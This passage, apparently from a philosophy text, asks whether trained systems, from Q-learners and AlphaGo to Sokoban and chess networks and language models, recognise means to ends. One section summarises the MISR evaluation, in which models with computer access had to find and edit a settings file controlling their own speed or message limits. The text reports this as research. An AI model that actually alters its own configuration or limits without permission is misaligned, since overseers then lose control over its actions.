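The history is still useful evidence. Someone who knew that the programmer had used only one room would rightly expect a fixed sequence, and Epstein could say which responses his pigeons were combining because he had taught them those responses. But people sometimes read too much into a history. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, describes Betty, a New Caledonian crow in Oxford who had to choose between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. After another crow flew off with the hooked wire, Betty, who had hardly ever handled anything like wire, bent the straight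 one and lifted the bucket with it.

Some researchers thought Betty might understand how hooks work. Later studies found that her species naturally makes hooked tools, and the biologist Christian Rutz said she might have been like a little robot following a routine. However, Halina notes that nobody yet knew whether the crows had inherited a rigid routine or something more flexible. Betty sometimes modified a tool and then tried to lift the food with the wrong end. This counts more strongly against her understanding hooks, because it is evidence of what she understood at the time.

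### Morgan's canon

When an associative explanation and a more demanding one both fit an animal's behavior, many researchers choose the associative one, citing a rule that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under Morgan's canon, nobody may attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if one lower on the psychological scale could explain it. Morgan put instinct at the bottom of this scale, learning by association in the middle and reason at the top. So 84J would get no credit for reasoning as long as a chain of learned responses could explain his trips to the dock.

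In *Simple Minds*, Heyes rejects using Morgan's canon to settle such cases, although she also criticises researchers who ignore association altogether. Morgan justified the canon by claiming that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one, but not the reverse. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that Morgan's own account of how faculties evolve allows both. If reasoning is rare because it needs a large brain that uses a lot of energy, we have less reason to doubt that an animal with a large brain reasons. Chimpanzees are also closely related to humans, who certainly reason.

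Simplicity doesn't reliably favour association either, because an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. In the room with the chests, storing answers is a simpler kind of process than searching, but it takes 120 stored answers to match one search procedure.

Heyes concludes that researchers should always consider association as an explanation but never accept it by default, and should use experiments to decide. Her main example is a study in which Victoria Horner and colleagues (2011) let six female chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours. One colour earned a piece of banana for the chooser only, and the other earned a piece each for her and a partner in the next enclosure. The chimpanzees more often chose the token that fed both, but chose at random when they had no partner. Horner and colleagues took this as evidence that chimpanzees are sensitive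 to the needs of others.

Heyes noticed that the banana came in noisy paper. Each chimpanzee heard rustling just before she ate, so the sound may have become rewarding in itself. Choosing the token that fed both animals produced the sound twice. To test this explanation, an experimenter could play the rustling from the next enclosure while the chooser saw that her partner got nothing. If she only liked the sound, she should keep choosing that token.

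The original results give some support to the explanation that the chimpanzees liked the sound of rustling paper, since they were no more generous to relatives or close companions than to others. But Horner and colleagues also found that the chimpanzees chose the generous token more often just after the partner had drawn attention to herself. A liking for the sound would not explain this without a further assumption.

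We can also infer little about an animal's other abilities from the fact that it learns by association. Heyes lists evidence of associative learning in honeybees, garden snails, flatworms and people. In people, how efficiently someone learns associations helps predict their intelligence test scores, independently of working memory and processing speed.

### Are association and reasoning rivals?

Heyes still contrasts the two processes. In the associative explanation, one representation activates another, and the representations are little more than traces of what the animal has sensed. In the more demanding explanation, the animal applies rules to abstract representations. An earlier chapter by Papineau and Heyes, "Rational or Associative?" (2006), questioned how far this contrast can be relied on. The Japanese quail that copied only rewarded actions seemed to draw a sensible inference from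 the other bird's reward. Papineau and Heyes argued that an associative mechanism might produce this behaviour, and that finding one would not rule out the behaviour being rational.

Dickinson made a related case in "Associative Learning and Animal Cognition" (2012), using a model in which associations together produce rational control. Seeing a lever activates a rat's representation of pressing it, which activates a representation of the pellet and then the value the rat now places on pellets. A high value strengthens the tendency to press, and a low value weakens it, as when pellets have made the rat ill. Each step is an association, but together the steps meet Heyes and Dickinson's criteria of belief and desire, just as simple switches together add in a calculator. The rat presses because it expects pressing to produce a pellet and wants one.

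This arrangement is not yet instrumental reasoning, because two things can become associated even when neither affects the other. The second monkey, who saw only open coconuts at the dock, would associate the two even if 84J had bitten the coconuts open first. To recognise the dock as a means of opening coconuts, she would have to represent what would happen if she took a whole coconut there and threw it. A mechanism built from associations might represent that, but a mere association between the dock and open coconuts does not.

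Trial and error is also less opposed to reasoning than it seemed, since an animal may do some of it in thought, which is how Millikan describes simulation. Halina mentions that Daniel Dennett calls animals that can do this "Popperian creatures", after the philosopher of science Karl Popper. They can test a hypothesis without the risk of acting on it, but they still need causal knowledge to predict the result.

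If this view is right, calling an animal's behaviour "just association" or "just trial and error" is no objection to the claim that it reasons. But having a response to each familiar situation still differs from having knowledge that one can use in new combinations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses a version of this distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Finishing the phrase "curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas a logical rule such as Devitt's "if p then q" example does not depend on the subject matter.

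The procedure that works backwards from the locked door is general in the same way, since it works for any set of chests and keys. Some philosophers would accept a more inclusive standard, described by Millière and Buckner, on which an animal can make practical inferences by comparing situations on something like a mental map, without strictly logical rules. On either standard, we have to ask how far the animal's present process extends to new cases, and we can't work that out just from knowing that it learned by association.

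### Trained systems as agents

Some philosophers think a history of learning is necessary for agency. Fred Dretske held that an output is an action only if the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, and has learned this partly because the state correlates with something in the environment. A bird that learns to peck red pellets meets this condition. It has a visual state that correlates with red pellets, and that state comes to cause pecking because pecking red pellets has been rewarding. A thermostat does not, because its makers built it to switch on the heating when the temperature is low.

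Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's condition is too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to assign pictures to 1,000 categories. Some of its internal states correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected those states with the label "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet would count as an agent under Dretske's condition, although it pursues no goal.

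For Butlin, reinforcement learning provides an element of agency that AlexNet lacked. During training, AlexNet received the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situations it will face, so to do well it has to learn actions that lead to reward later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and argues that a system capable of it that also meets Dretske's condition is an agent in a minimal sense.

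One of his examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It uses a method called Q-learning, in which Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. In a simplified form, the learner updates this estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action there according to the current estimates. The learning rate is α, and γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at 0. The player of a game can take a coin worth 1 or climb a ladder, which earns nothing but leads to a jewel worth 10. Taking either the coin or the jewel ends the game. The first time the player climbs the ladder and takes the jewel, the estimated value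 of taking the jewel rises to 5. The second time, the estimated value of climbing rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the player will now prefer the ladder.

This is essentially the same process as the chain that could take 84J to the dock, so the player would keep climbing for a while if the programmer removed the jewel. Instrumental behaviour in Butlin's sense therefore does not require recognising that one thing is a means to another.

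Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further. He thinks it reasonable to say that learners act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search forward through possible actions. As Dung summarises the argument in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, these systems represent what their actions would lead to and how valuable that would be, so they act on facts that count in favour of those actions, given their goals. A player of this kind would stop climbing the ladder as soon as its model showed that the jewel was gone.

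Dung replies that calculating the results of possible actions is only model-based control. A person's brain also calculates the results of possible movements, using representations that she can't reflect on or consciously experience, and we would not call these her reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine in new ways and adjust to new evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, but leaves open whether something less would be enough.

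The requirement that a reasoner reflect is close to Korsgaard's, and the woman with the paper clip recognised a means without reflecting on her reasons. The requirement that beliefs be flexible is more relevant here, because a system that could not combine what it knew about wire with what it knew about plastic could not have thought of using the clip.

Dung treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency, so that one system can score higher than another on some and lower on others:

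| Dimension | What it measures | Dung's view of trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system keeps seeking certain states, and at a higher level whether it computes the value of outcomes | Many systems reach the minimal level, including chess programs and large language models |
| Autonomy | Whether it starts acting without outside help and relies on what it has learned | Game-playing learners act continuously, but ChatGPT waits for a prompt |
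| Efficacy | Whether it affects the world without a person's help | Low for game players, whose world is virtual, and lacking in a model that only writes text |
| Planning | How far ahead it can plan, starting from a learned sensitivity to what is useful for later goals | Reinforcement learners reach the minimal level |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons | Some present or near-future learners that use models might have the required beliefs |

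The low scores apply to language models that only answer prompts with text. Millière and Buckner describe newer systems that connect a language model to tools and databases, which can do more without a person's help.

### Whose goal is it?

One objection is that DQN plays for points only because its designers made points its reward, so the goal belongs to them and the program is no more an agent than a hammer is. Millière and Buckner report that Butlin accepts part of this objection in a later paper, where he distinguishes having goals from having desires. To have desires, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and acquire a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from designers, so they don't have desires in this sense.

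Recognising a means does not require having chosen the goal, though the objection may be right about desires. An assistant who looks for a knife to open her employer's post is reasoning about how to reach someone else's goal. 84J did not choose to want food either. The objection is stronger when the goal exists only in the designer's mind and plays no part in what the system computes. For example, a program may open a door by following a fixed list of moves when only the programmer has the goal of opening it.

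Butlin and Dung both require that sensitivity to useful steps be learned. Suppose the programmer wrote an exact copy of the trained chest-opening program by hand. Both programs would carry out the same search, but on this view only the trained one would have the relevant kind of agency. Dennett raised a similar objection to Dretske, asking why learning should matter when evolution or design could produce the same link. Butlin grants Dretske the requirement without fully defending it, but points out that without it even simple devices and plants would count, such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour in midsummer.

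We may need a requirement of this kind to explain what a system is supposed to do, and so what counts as failure. Butlin's wider project is about such standards. But the requirement can't explain why only one of the two programs would recognise the red key as a means, because both use the key in exactly the same way.

### AlphaGo's imagined games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an example of a system that learned by training and searches when it acts. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so no program can examine every continuation.

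To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network on 28.4 million positions from human games until it predicted the expert's next move 56% of the time. The network then improved by playing millions of games against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate from a position who would win. Before each real move, AlphaGo uses both networks to explore a tree of possible games. It follows a promising line of play, adds a new move, and estimates how good the resulting position is, partly by playing the game quickly to the end. It then updates its estimates for the moves that led there. After many repetitions, it plays the move it has explored most often.

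Halina assesses AlphaGo by the standards that psychologists apply to animals solving problems. They look in particular for the ability to simulate an action before taking it and the ability to use general knowledge about objects in new situations. In her view, AlphaGo has something like the first ability, because it can explore a move without playing it and tries moves that its training does not recommend. Even without any search, its first network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur program. So AlphaGo's skill comes partly from trained responses and partly from trying out moves in simulated games.

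AlphaGo's search also comes fairly close to the comparison between interventions that defines a difference-maker. For each move it considers, the program estimates how often it would win if it made that move from the present position. Because the simulation sets the move, the estimate does not depend on what sort of player usually makes it. The move has value for the program only as a way of winning.

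AlphaGo does much worse on general knowledge. Its networks can handle only a standard-size board and one set of rules. People can easily adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives a player extra points for occupying all four corners, but AlphaGo can't. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm, but it had to be trained separately for each game, and nothing it learned in one carried over to another. Halina concludes that AlphaGo does not solve problems the way insightful animals are thought to, although she credits it with its own kind of creativity. For example, it plays repeatedly along the second line from the edge, which a Go proverb calls the route to defeat, and professionals have adopted the idea.

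The definition of instrumental reasoning does not include Descartes's demand for breadth, so a search limited to a single game can still be reasoning. AlphaGo's limitation is severe, though. It can respond to a position that nobody has ever seen, but information about a change in the rules cannot affect what it does, so if it recognises means, it does so only within standard Go.

### Are language models just repeating us?

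A large language model can do a much wider range of tasks. It first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vast amount of text. Developers then adjust it so that people rate its answers more highly. Unlike AlphaGo's games against itself, the text contains many examples of people finding means to ends, so a model that suggests using a straightened paper clip to open a sealed package may just be repeating someone's tip.

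Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because its initial training rewarded predicting tokens. The inference treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Similarly, natural selection favoured our ancestors for having offspring, but people do many things other than reproduce.

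A language model also cannot be a simple store of answers. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. Language models do memorise some text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that was not in their training data.

A more careful sceptic can say that models adapt familiar solutions and fail when a problem is too unfamiliar. There is evidence for this. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail at variations on the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But people are also more likely to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, and we don't conclude that they cannot reason. So such mistakes are compatible with reasoning, though this does not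 show that the models reason.

Many recent models write out a series of steps before answering, which improves their results, but these steps are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Some studies have found that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right. Models have even performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

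Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) responds to the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of words without understanding them. It argues that representing the world could be a good means of predicting text. Some grasp of physics, for instance, helps in predicting the next word of a physics textbook. That is plausible, but such a representation is a means in the same sense that the goose's pull is a means of having more descendants. Training may favour a representation because it is useful, without the model representing anything as useful.

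They also answer the worry that a model can't have beliefs because it stops learning when training ends. A model can still use new information in a prompt, even though the numbers set by training stay the same. If someone tells it that the package is made of reinforced plastic, it may suggest scissors instead of the paper clip. It would then have changed its advice without a new series of failures, as an instrumental reasoner should. But this is good evidence of instrumental reasoning only if the training text didn't already contain the same advice for the same problem.

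### Stable dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein mainly ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, which they take to require internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong, partly because of measurements inside networks. Their test does not require insight in either sense, since a model could pass it by working through a problem slowly.

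The evidence about dispositions is less clear. A model that only writes text has few ways to act, though Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who did nothing but write text could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 made higher offers if it had previously played the receiver. This looks like learning what the other side needs, but a model might also pick up the pattern from human accounts of such games.

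They regard instability as the most serious problem. A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, whereas an agent with a goal should find ways to pursue it however someone phrases the request. One reply is that every conversation creates a new agent with its own goals, so a model wants to win when it plays chess but does not care about chess when asked for a poem. Another is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads it to say different things to different people.

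A model could reason instrumentally even if each conversation is treated as a separate agent, since the woman with the headphones needs her goal only until the package is open. But the model would still have to pursue its goal consistently within each conversation. The claim that a model aims to please the user is harder to test, because almost any answer might please someone. A researcher would have to specify in advance what the user wants, then check whether the model finds different ways to provide it. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive and suggest testing whether a model's strategies in games survive changes in the prompt. They were writing about models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, so their conclusion may not apply to later ones.

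### What follows for moral status?

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Dung notes that most philosophers base moral status on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but that several have recently suggested that some form of agency might be enough without consciousness. Dung does not endorse this suggestion, but uses the five dimensions to make it more precise. A system that seeks and avoids nothing has no agency-based interests. Minimal goal-directedness is not enough for moral status, because a system's interests may not matter to it in the relevant way. They might begin to matter morally if the system could reflect on and endorse them. Long-term plans could also affect whether killing it would be wrong, since death would frustrate them.

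Goldstein and Levinstein write that, on one important view, we can harm a being by frustrating its desires, so whether language models have desires bears on whether we can harm them. They add that desires may not be enough and that something else, such as consciousness, may also be necessary.

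## What have tests of trained networks found?

Whether a system has desires, or recognises anything as a means, depends partly on what it computes when it acts. Researchers can study this computation far more directly in an artificial network than in an ape, because they can record every number the network produces and change any of them. Animal research seldom allows this, though Coutureau and Killcross came fairly close when they shut down part of a rat's cortex and found that the rat still knew which food its lever gave.

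Novelty is harder to establish. Nobody could have told Jane about spitting into a tube, but a language model may well have read about a chimpanzee doing it, so a model that suggests adding water may just be recalling the solution. This problem, called contamination, tends to grow as a test becomes better known, because people post the answers where developers collect text for the next model. Researchers can reduce it by randomly generating so many problems that a network can have seen only a few of them, but the network may still have practised problems of the same kind, as the chest-opening program had.

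Unlike 84J, language models can also explain their answers. But an explanation is more text that the model has learned to write, and Millière and Buckner gave reasons not to trust it as a record of how the model reached its answer. A model that writes "water will raise the peanut" can state the link between M and G. Testing whether the link guides its choice requires changing the link and seeing whether the choice changes too.

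Researchers studying a network's internal activity usually begin by training a probe, a small separate program, to predict some fact from that activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 case in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using only the model's activity, probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

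That result doesn't establish that the model represents the board and uses it to choose moves. The model may have stored only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned the rules during its own training and worked out the board from that list. Or the model may have held information about the board without using it. To rule out both possibilities, researchers edit the activity that the probe reads, for instance so that a black square becomes white, and check whether the model's next move changes to suit the edited board.

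### Judging a planner by its play

Most of the evidence about planning inside networks comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible. If a box has to move left and the player is standing to its left, the player must first walk around to its right, and standing there earns no reward in itself. Here A is the player on the left of the box, M is the player on its right, and G is the box on its target.

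In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game by model-free reinforcement learning. The network had a memory and processed each board three times before every move, but they gave it no model of how boxes move and no procedure for searching through moves. They judged planning by behaviour alone, looking for three signs: success on unfamiliar levels, learning from relatively little data, and better play with more time to think.

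After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of test levels it had not trained on. A rival system with a built-in way of simulating its moves solved 84%. But a large network of a type designed for recognising images solved 96%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning unless that network was planning too. The two networks differed more in how fast they learned. After 20 million steps, the first network solved 80% of levels and the image network solved 14%.

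Guez and colleagues also used the game Boxworld, which is much like the room of locked chests. The player collects coloured keys, each of which works only once and opens a box of the same colour, so opening the wrong box can lead to a dead end. After 200 million steps, their network solved about 80% of these puzzles and the best image network solved about 50%, though several kinds of network eventually solved nearly all of them.

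Thinking time is the most interesting of the three signs because a stored response should not improve while the player stands still. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), six extra steps of thinking at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Without the extra time, the network tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the way for the others. These results are consistent with a network that acts before it has finished planning, but also with one that needs several steps to process a complicated board, so behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

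Wang and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2018 with the two-step task. They used model-free learning to train a network with a memory, and its choices followed the model-based pattern. Guez and colleagues cite this as support for the idea that ordinary networks can learn such behaviour. However, a network with a memory could also have produced the pattern out of habit, like the learner that Akam and colleagues simulated.

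### Reading a plan and changing it

Six years after the first Sokoban results, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of the same design (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They counted a network as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both facts concern the future, so the board doesn't show them directly. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. When they drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. If they made the player wait for five steps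 before acting, the arrows became more accurate during the wait. So the extra computation seemed to improve a plan, and not just the network's representation of the board.

They then built levels that offered a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. By adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one, they tried to make it take the long route and still solve the level. For comparison, they added patterns from untrained, random probes. The table gives the share of levels in which this worked, for each of the network's three layers:

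| Layer changed | Player walks the long way | Same, with random patterns | Box goes the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often on the player's route, and their success varied widely between random probes. Even so, the gap was large, and largest for boxes in the third layer. The network took detours because it was carrying out a plan that someone had written into it, though an observer who saw only the detours would think it had chosen badly.

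These edits are strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mostly of examples from Bush and colleagues, such as a level where the arrows first mark a tempting short route, then shift to a longer one after the short one runs into a problem. The edits also don't show why the network puts an arrow on one square and not another. The network might have memorised what good routes tend to look like.

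### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) answered much of that question in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the connections inside a network of this design. They found that it keeps a set of maps of the board, which they call channels. In one kind of map, activity on a square means that if a box is there, the player will push it right. Other maps represent pushes in the other directions and the player's own movements.

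In a corridor with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, the target activates "push right" on square 5, since a box pushed right from there would land on the target. The connections then pass the activity back to square 4, because a box pushed right from 4 lands on 5. Meanwhile, the box activates square 2, and this activity spreads forward to 3. The two halves meet to form a complete route. A wall on square 4 produces negative activity, which spreads back towards the box and cancels the route. A different route, perhaps through the row below, can then replace it.

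This comes close to representing M because M leads to G. The network marks square 4 because of where a push from that square leads, and it could not build the backward half of the route without a target to start from. The process resembles the chain of values that could take 84J to the dock, but that chain took several meals to form and covered only a sequence he had already performed. The Sokoban network passes its signal back across a board that is new to it, while it is computing its moves.

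To test whether the network depends on these maps, Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the information the maps carried from one step to the next, leaving only what the network could work out again from the current board. Wiping the 59 maps that hold routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of maps wiped only partly explains this difference, because wiping a random 37 of the route maps still cut the share by 41.3%.

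The researchers also used what they had learned to make the network solve a larger level. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but when they made the connections that lengthen routes 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40 by 40 level. This resembles the test of a chest-opening program on a longer route than any it had practised, except that the network needed help. It had a general procedure, but its signal was too weak for the longest plans.

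It is less clear whether the representation is non-egocentric. The maps describe where boxes would go from squares far from the player, so they record more than what the player can do now. Bush and colleagues also found that the network formed plans on boards from which they had removed the player. This might mean that the network represents how boxes reach targets independently of itself, or that it has never had to represent the pusher as one of the causes, because the only boxes it has seen move are ones it moved itself.

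### Looking ahead in chess

Chess offers a harder test, because the opponent also moves and a good first step can look like a mistake. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally searches through possible games, much as AlphaGo does. The researchers switched off the search and used the network alone, which processes each position once and still plays at a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

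In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn captures it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. The position after the capture is M. White has lost a knight for nothing, so the only reason to bring M about is the checkmate that follows.

The network handles each of the 64 squares separately, so Jenner and colleagues could test which squares it relied on. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, that square held information the network needed. They chose puzzles that the full network solved and a weaker version failed, because looking ahead is most likely to matter in those.

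The square where White's *next* piece would land mattered a great deal. Overwriting its activity in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Overwriting the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

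They also found a single connection that often carries information from the landing square of the later move to the landing square of the first. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a simple probe could read off the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

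So the network's choice of the first move depends on a move it could only make afterwards. This is good evidence that it brings about M because of what M makes possible, at least in these puzzles. The network might instead have merely learned which pairs of moves go together, without representing how one allows the other. Jenner and colleagues found partial evidence against this explanation. Parts of the network follow the way a particular piece moves and seem to work out what that piece could do from its future square. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and the effects they found were weaker when the opponent's reply landed somewhere other than the square of the first move.

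A network can find the means to an end without using it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) re-examined this network and worked out which move it would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at the middle layers, but its final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and compared them with 23,601 that the network solved and that met the same standards. The same signs of look-ahead appeared in both groups, with somewhat smaller effects in the forgotten puzzles.

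Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. Yet a separate part of the network, which estimates who will win, gave a higher rating to the position after the correct move 97% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible. When they shifted the network's activity away from safe play, it chose the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. A shift towards aggressive play might help with sacrifices whatever caused the mistake, but it could hardly help this often unless the network had already come close to the answer.

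A person can be in the same position. The woman with the headphones might see that a kitchen knife would open the package but leave the knife in the drawer because she is wary of knives. In both cases the agent has recognised a means but does not act on it, so there is no instrumental action to explain. Anyone who judged the network by its moves alone would conclude that it had missed the solution.

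### Would the agent still act if it already had M?

Researchers have not mapped any large language model as thoroughly as the Sokoban network, so tests of these models' goals still depend mostly on what they write. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal test for such cases. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, someone who waters her plants to make them grow would stop watering them if they were certain to grow anyway.

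The woman with the paper clip makes a convenient small case. Suppose that having the package open is worth 10 to her, that unfolding the clip costs her 1 in effort, and that a straight wire is sure to get the package open. Her choice is between unfolding the clip and leaving it alone:

Unfold the clip: 10 − 1 = 9

Leave the clip alone: 0

Leave the clip alone, but with a straight wire guaranteed: 10

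The last figure is at least as high as the first, so she intended to get a straight wire. Suppose unfolding the clip also scratches her desk. If the desk would get scratched either way, leaving the clip alone would still be worth at most 0, less than 9, so the scratch was a side effect. Ward and colleagues add further conditions for agents that act for several reasons at once, or whose reasons apply only in some circumstances.

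By this test, she also intended to have the package open, since leaving the clip alone would also be worth 10 if the package were already open. The test therefore counts both means and ends as intended. To tell them apart, one can guarantee G and see whether the agent still pursues M. If the woman enjoyed unfolding paper clips, at a value of 2, she would unfold this one even with the package open, because the pleasure would outweigh the effort.

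An observer usually doesn't know how much an agent values an outcome. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version of the test, in which the observer fixes an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice under every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change, conditions that real agents rarely meet.

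Researchers applied the second version to CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One network had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the player, the player still ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin didn't fully explain why it ran there. Another network, trained with coins in many places, did change course. The two networks might look identical on the original levels, just as two chest-opening programs might in a room that never changes.

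Ward and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 by changing the prompt to fix what a user had already said. When told to get the user to say "banana", GPT-4 dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple". In the most relevant case, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed "monkey" first, and asked about a fruit that monkeys are fond of. Once the user had said "monkey", it turned to "banana".

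Here M is the user saying "monkey", which GPT-4 had no other evident reason to seek. But GPT-4 did not have to discover the means, because the prompt included the connection between M and G. The prompt also included instructions to produce the kind of reasoning GPT-4 then wrote. A stronger test would change the connection halfway through, for instance by announcing that the user now has to say "parrot" first. Another test would let the user say "banana" at the outset and check whether GPT-4 still tried to get the user to say "monkey".

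Ward and colleagues report a case in which their test may give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, and named the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More plausibly, GPT-4 had not connected the text with explosives until he named one, or the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A single added sentence can change how a model interprets the situation as well as the outcome the researcher meant to set. Editing the network's internal activity is more precise when researchers know where to edit.

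### Finding a means that nobody mentions

Tolman's rats and the rat in the two halls suggest another test for language models, which is to describe a layout and then move the reward or change a route. Momennejad and colleagues tested eight models this way in "Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval" (2023). The models handled some simple layouts, but in others they invented connections or went round in circles. A model that had only stored advice about familiar places would fail in this way, and so would one that could reason but lost track of a long description.

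In those tests the description contained everything relevant. Fronsdal and Lindner (2024), in *MISR*, tested whether a model would look for a means that nobody had pointed out. They gave it control of a computer and a simple task, such as solving a set of arithmetic problems within a time limit. The model worked too slowly to finish in time unless it first edited a settings file, somewhere on the computer, that controlled its speed. In other tasks it had to raise a limit on the number of messages it could send, or repair a calculator program that gave obviously wrong answers.

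A model might fail because it never thought of editing the file or because it couldn't. Fronsdal and Lindner therefore ran some versions with explicit instructions to edit the file and others with only the arithmetic. Animal studies often lack this control. If an ape doesn't spit into a tube, researchers can't ask it to do so to check whether it is able.

The most capable models of the day did best, and scores fell as Fronsdal and Lindner removed hints. No model passed the hardest versions. Even the successes relied on general instructions that Fronsdal and Lindner had worded to bring out this sort of thinking. These instructions raised scores by 5% to 20%, depending on the task. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their failures are a poor guide to what models can do two years later. A later success would also be hard to interpret, because Fronsdal and Lindner published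 the tasks and a newer model may have learned from them.

The tasks also leave some doubt about whether a successful model inferred the means or came across it by chance. A model that opens every file on the computer will eventually find the settings, and may edit them because they look like something to edit. The pigeons and the box with the funnel raised the same problem, and a similar control would help here. The computer could hold a second settings file that is just as easy to find but has no effect on the task. A model that understood what it needed should not edit that file.

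In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton write that current AI agents form and evaluate subgoals on the way to goals that people set for them. But they describe the models' ability to answer "what if?" questions as relatively shallow, and consider it an open question how far such agents can get towards genuine counterfactual reasoning. Recognising a difference-maker requires a counterfactual, but the woman with the paper clip needed only a shallow one, about a piece of wire and a sheet of plastic.

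### Rhymes and "aha moments"

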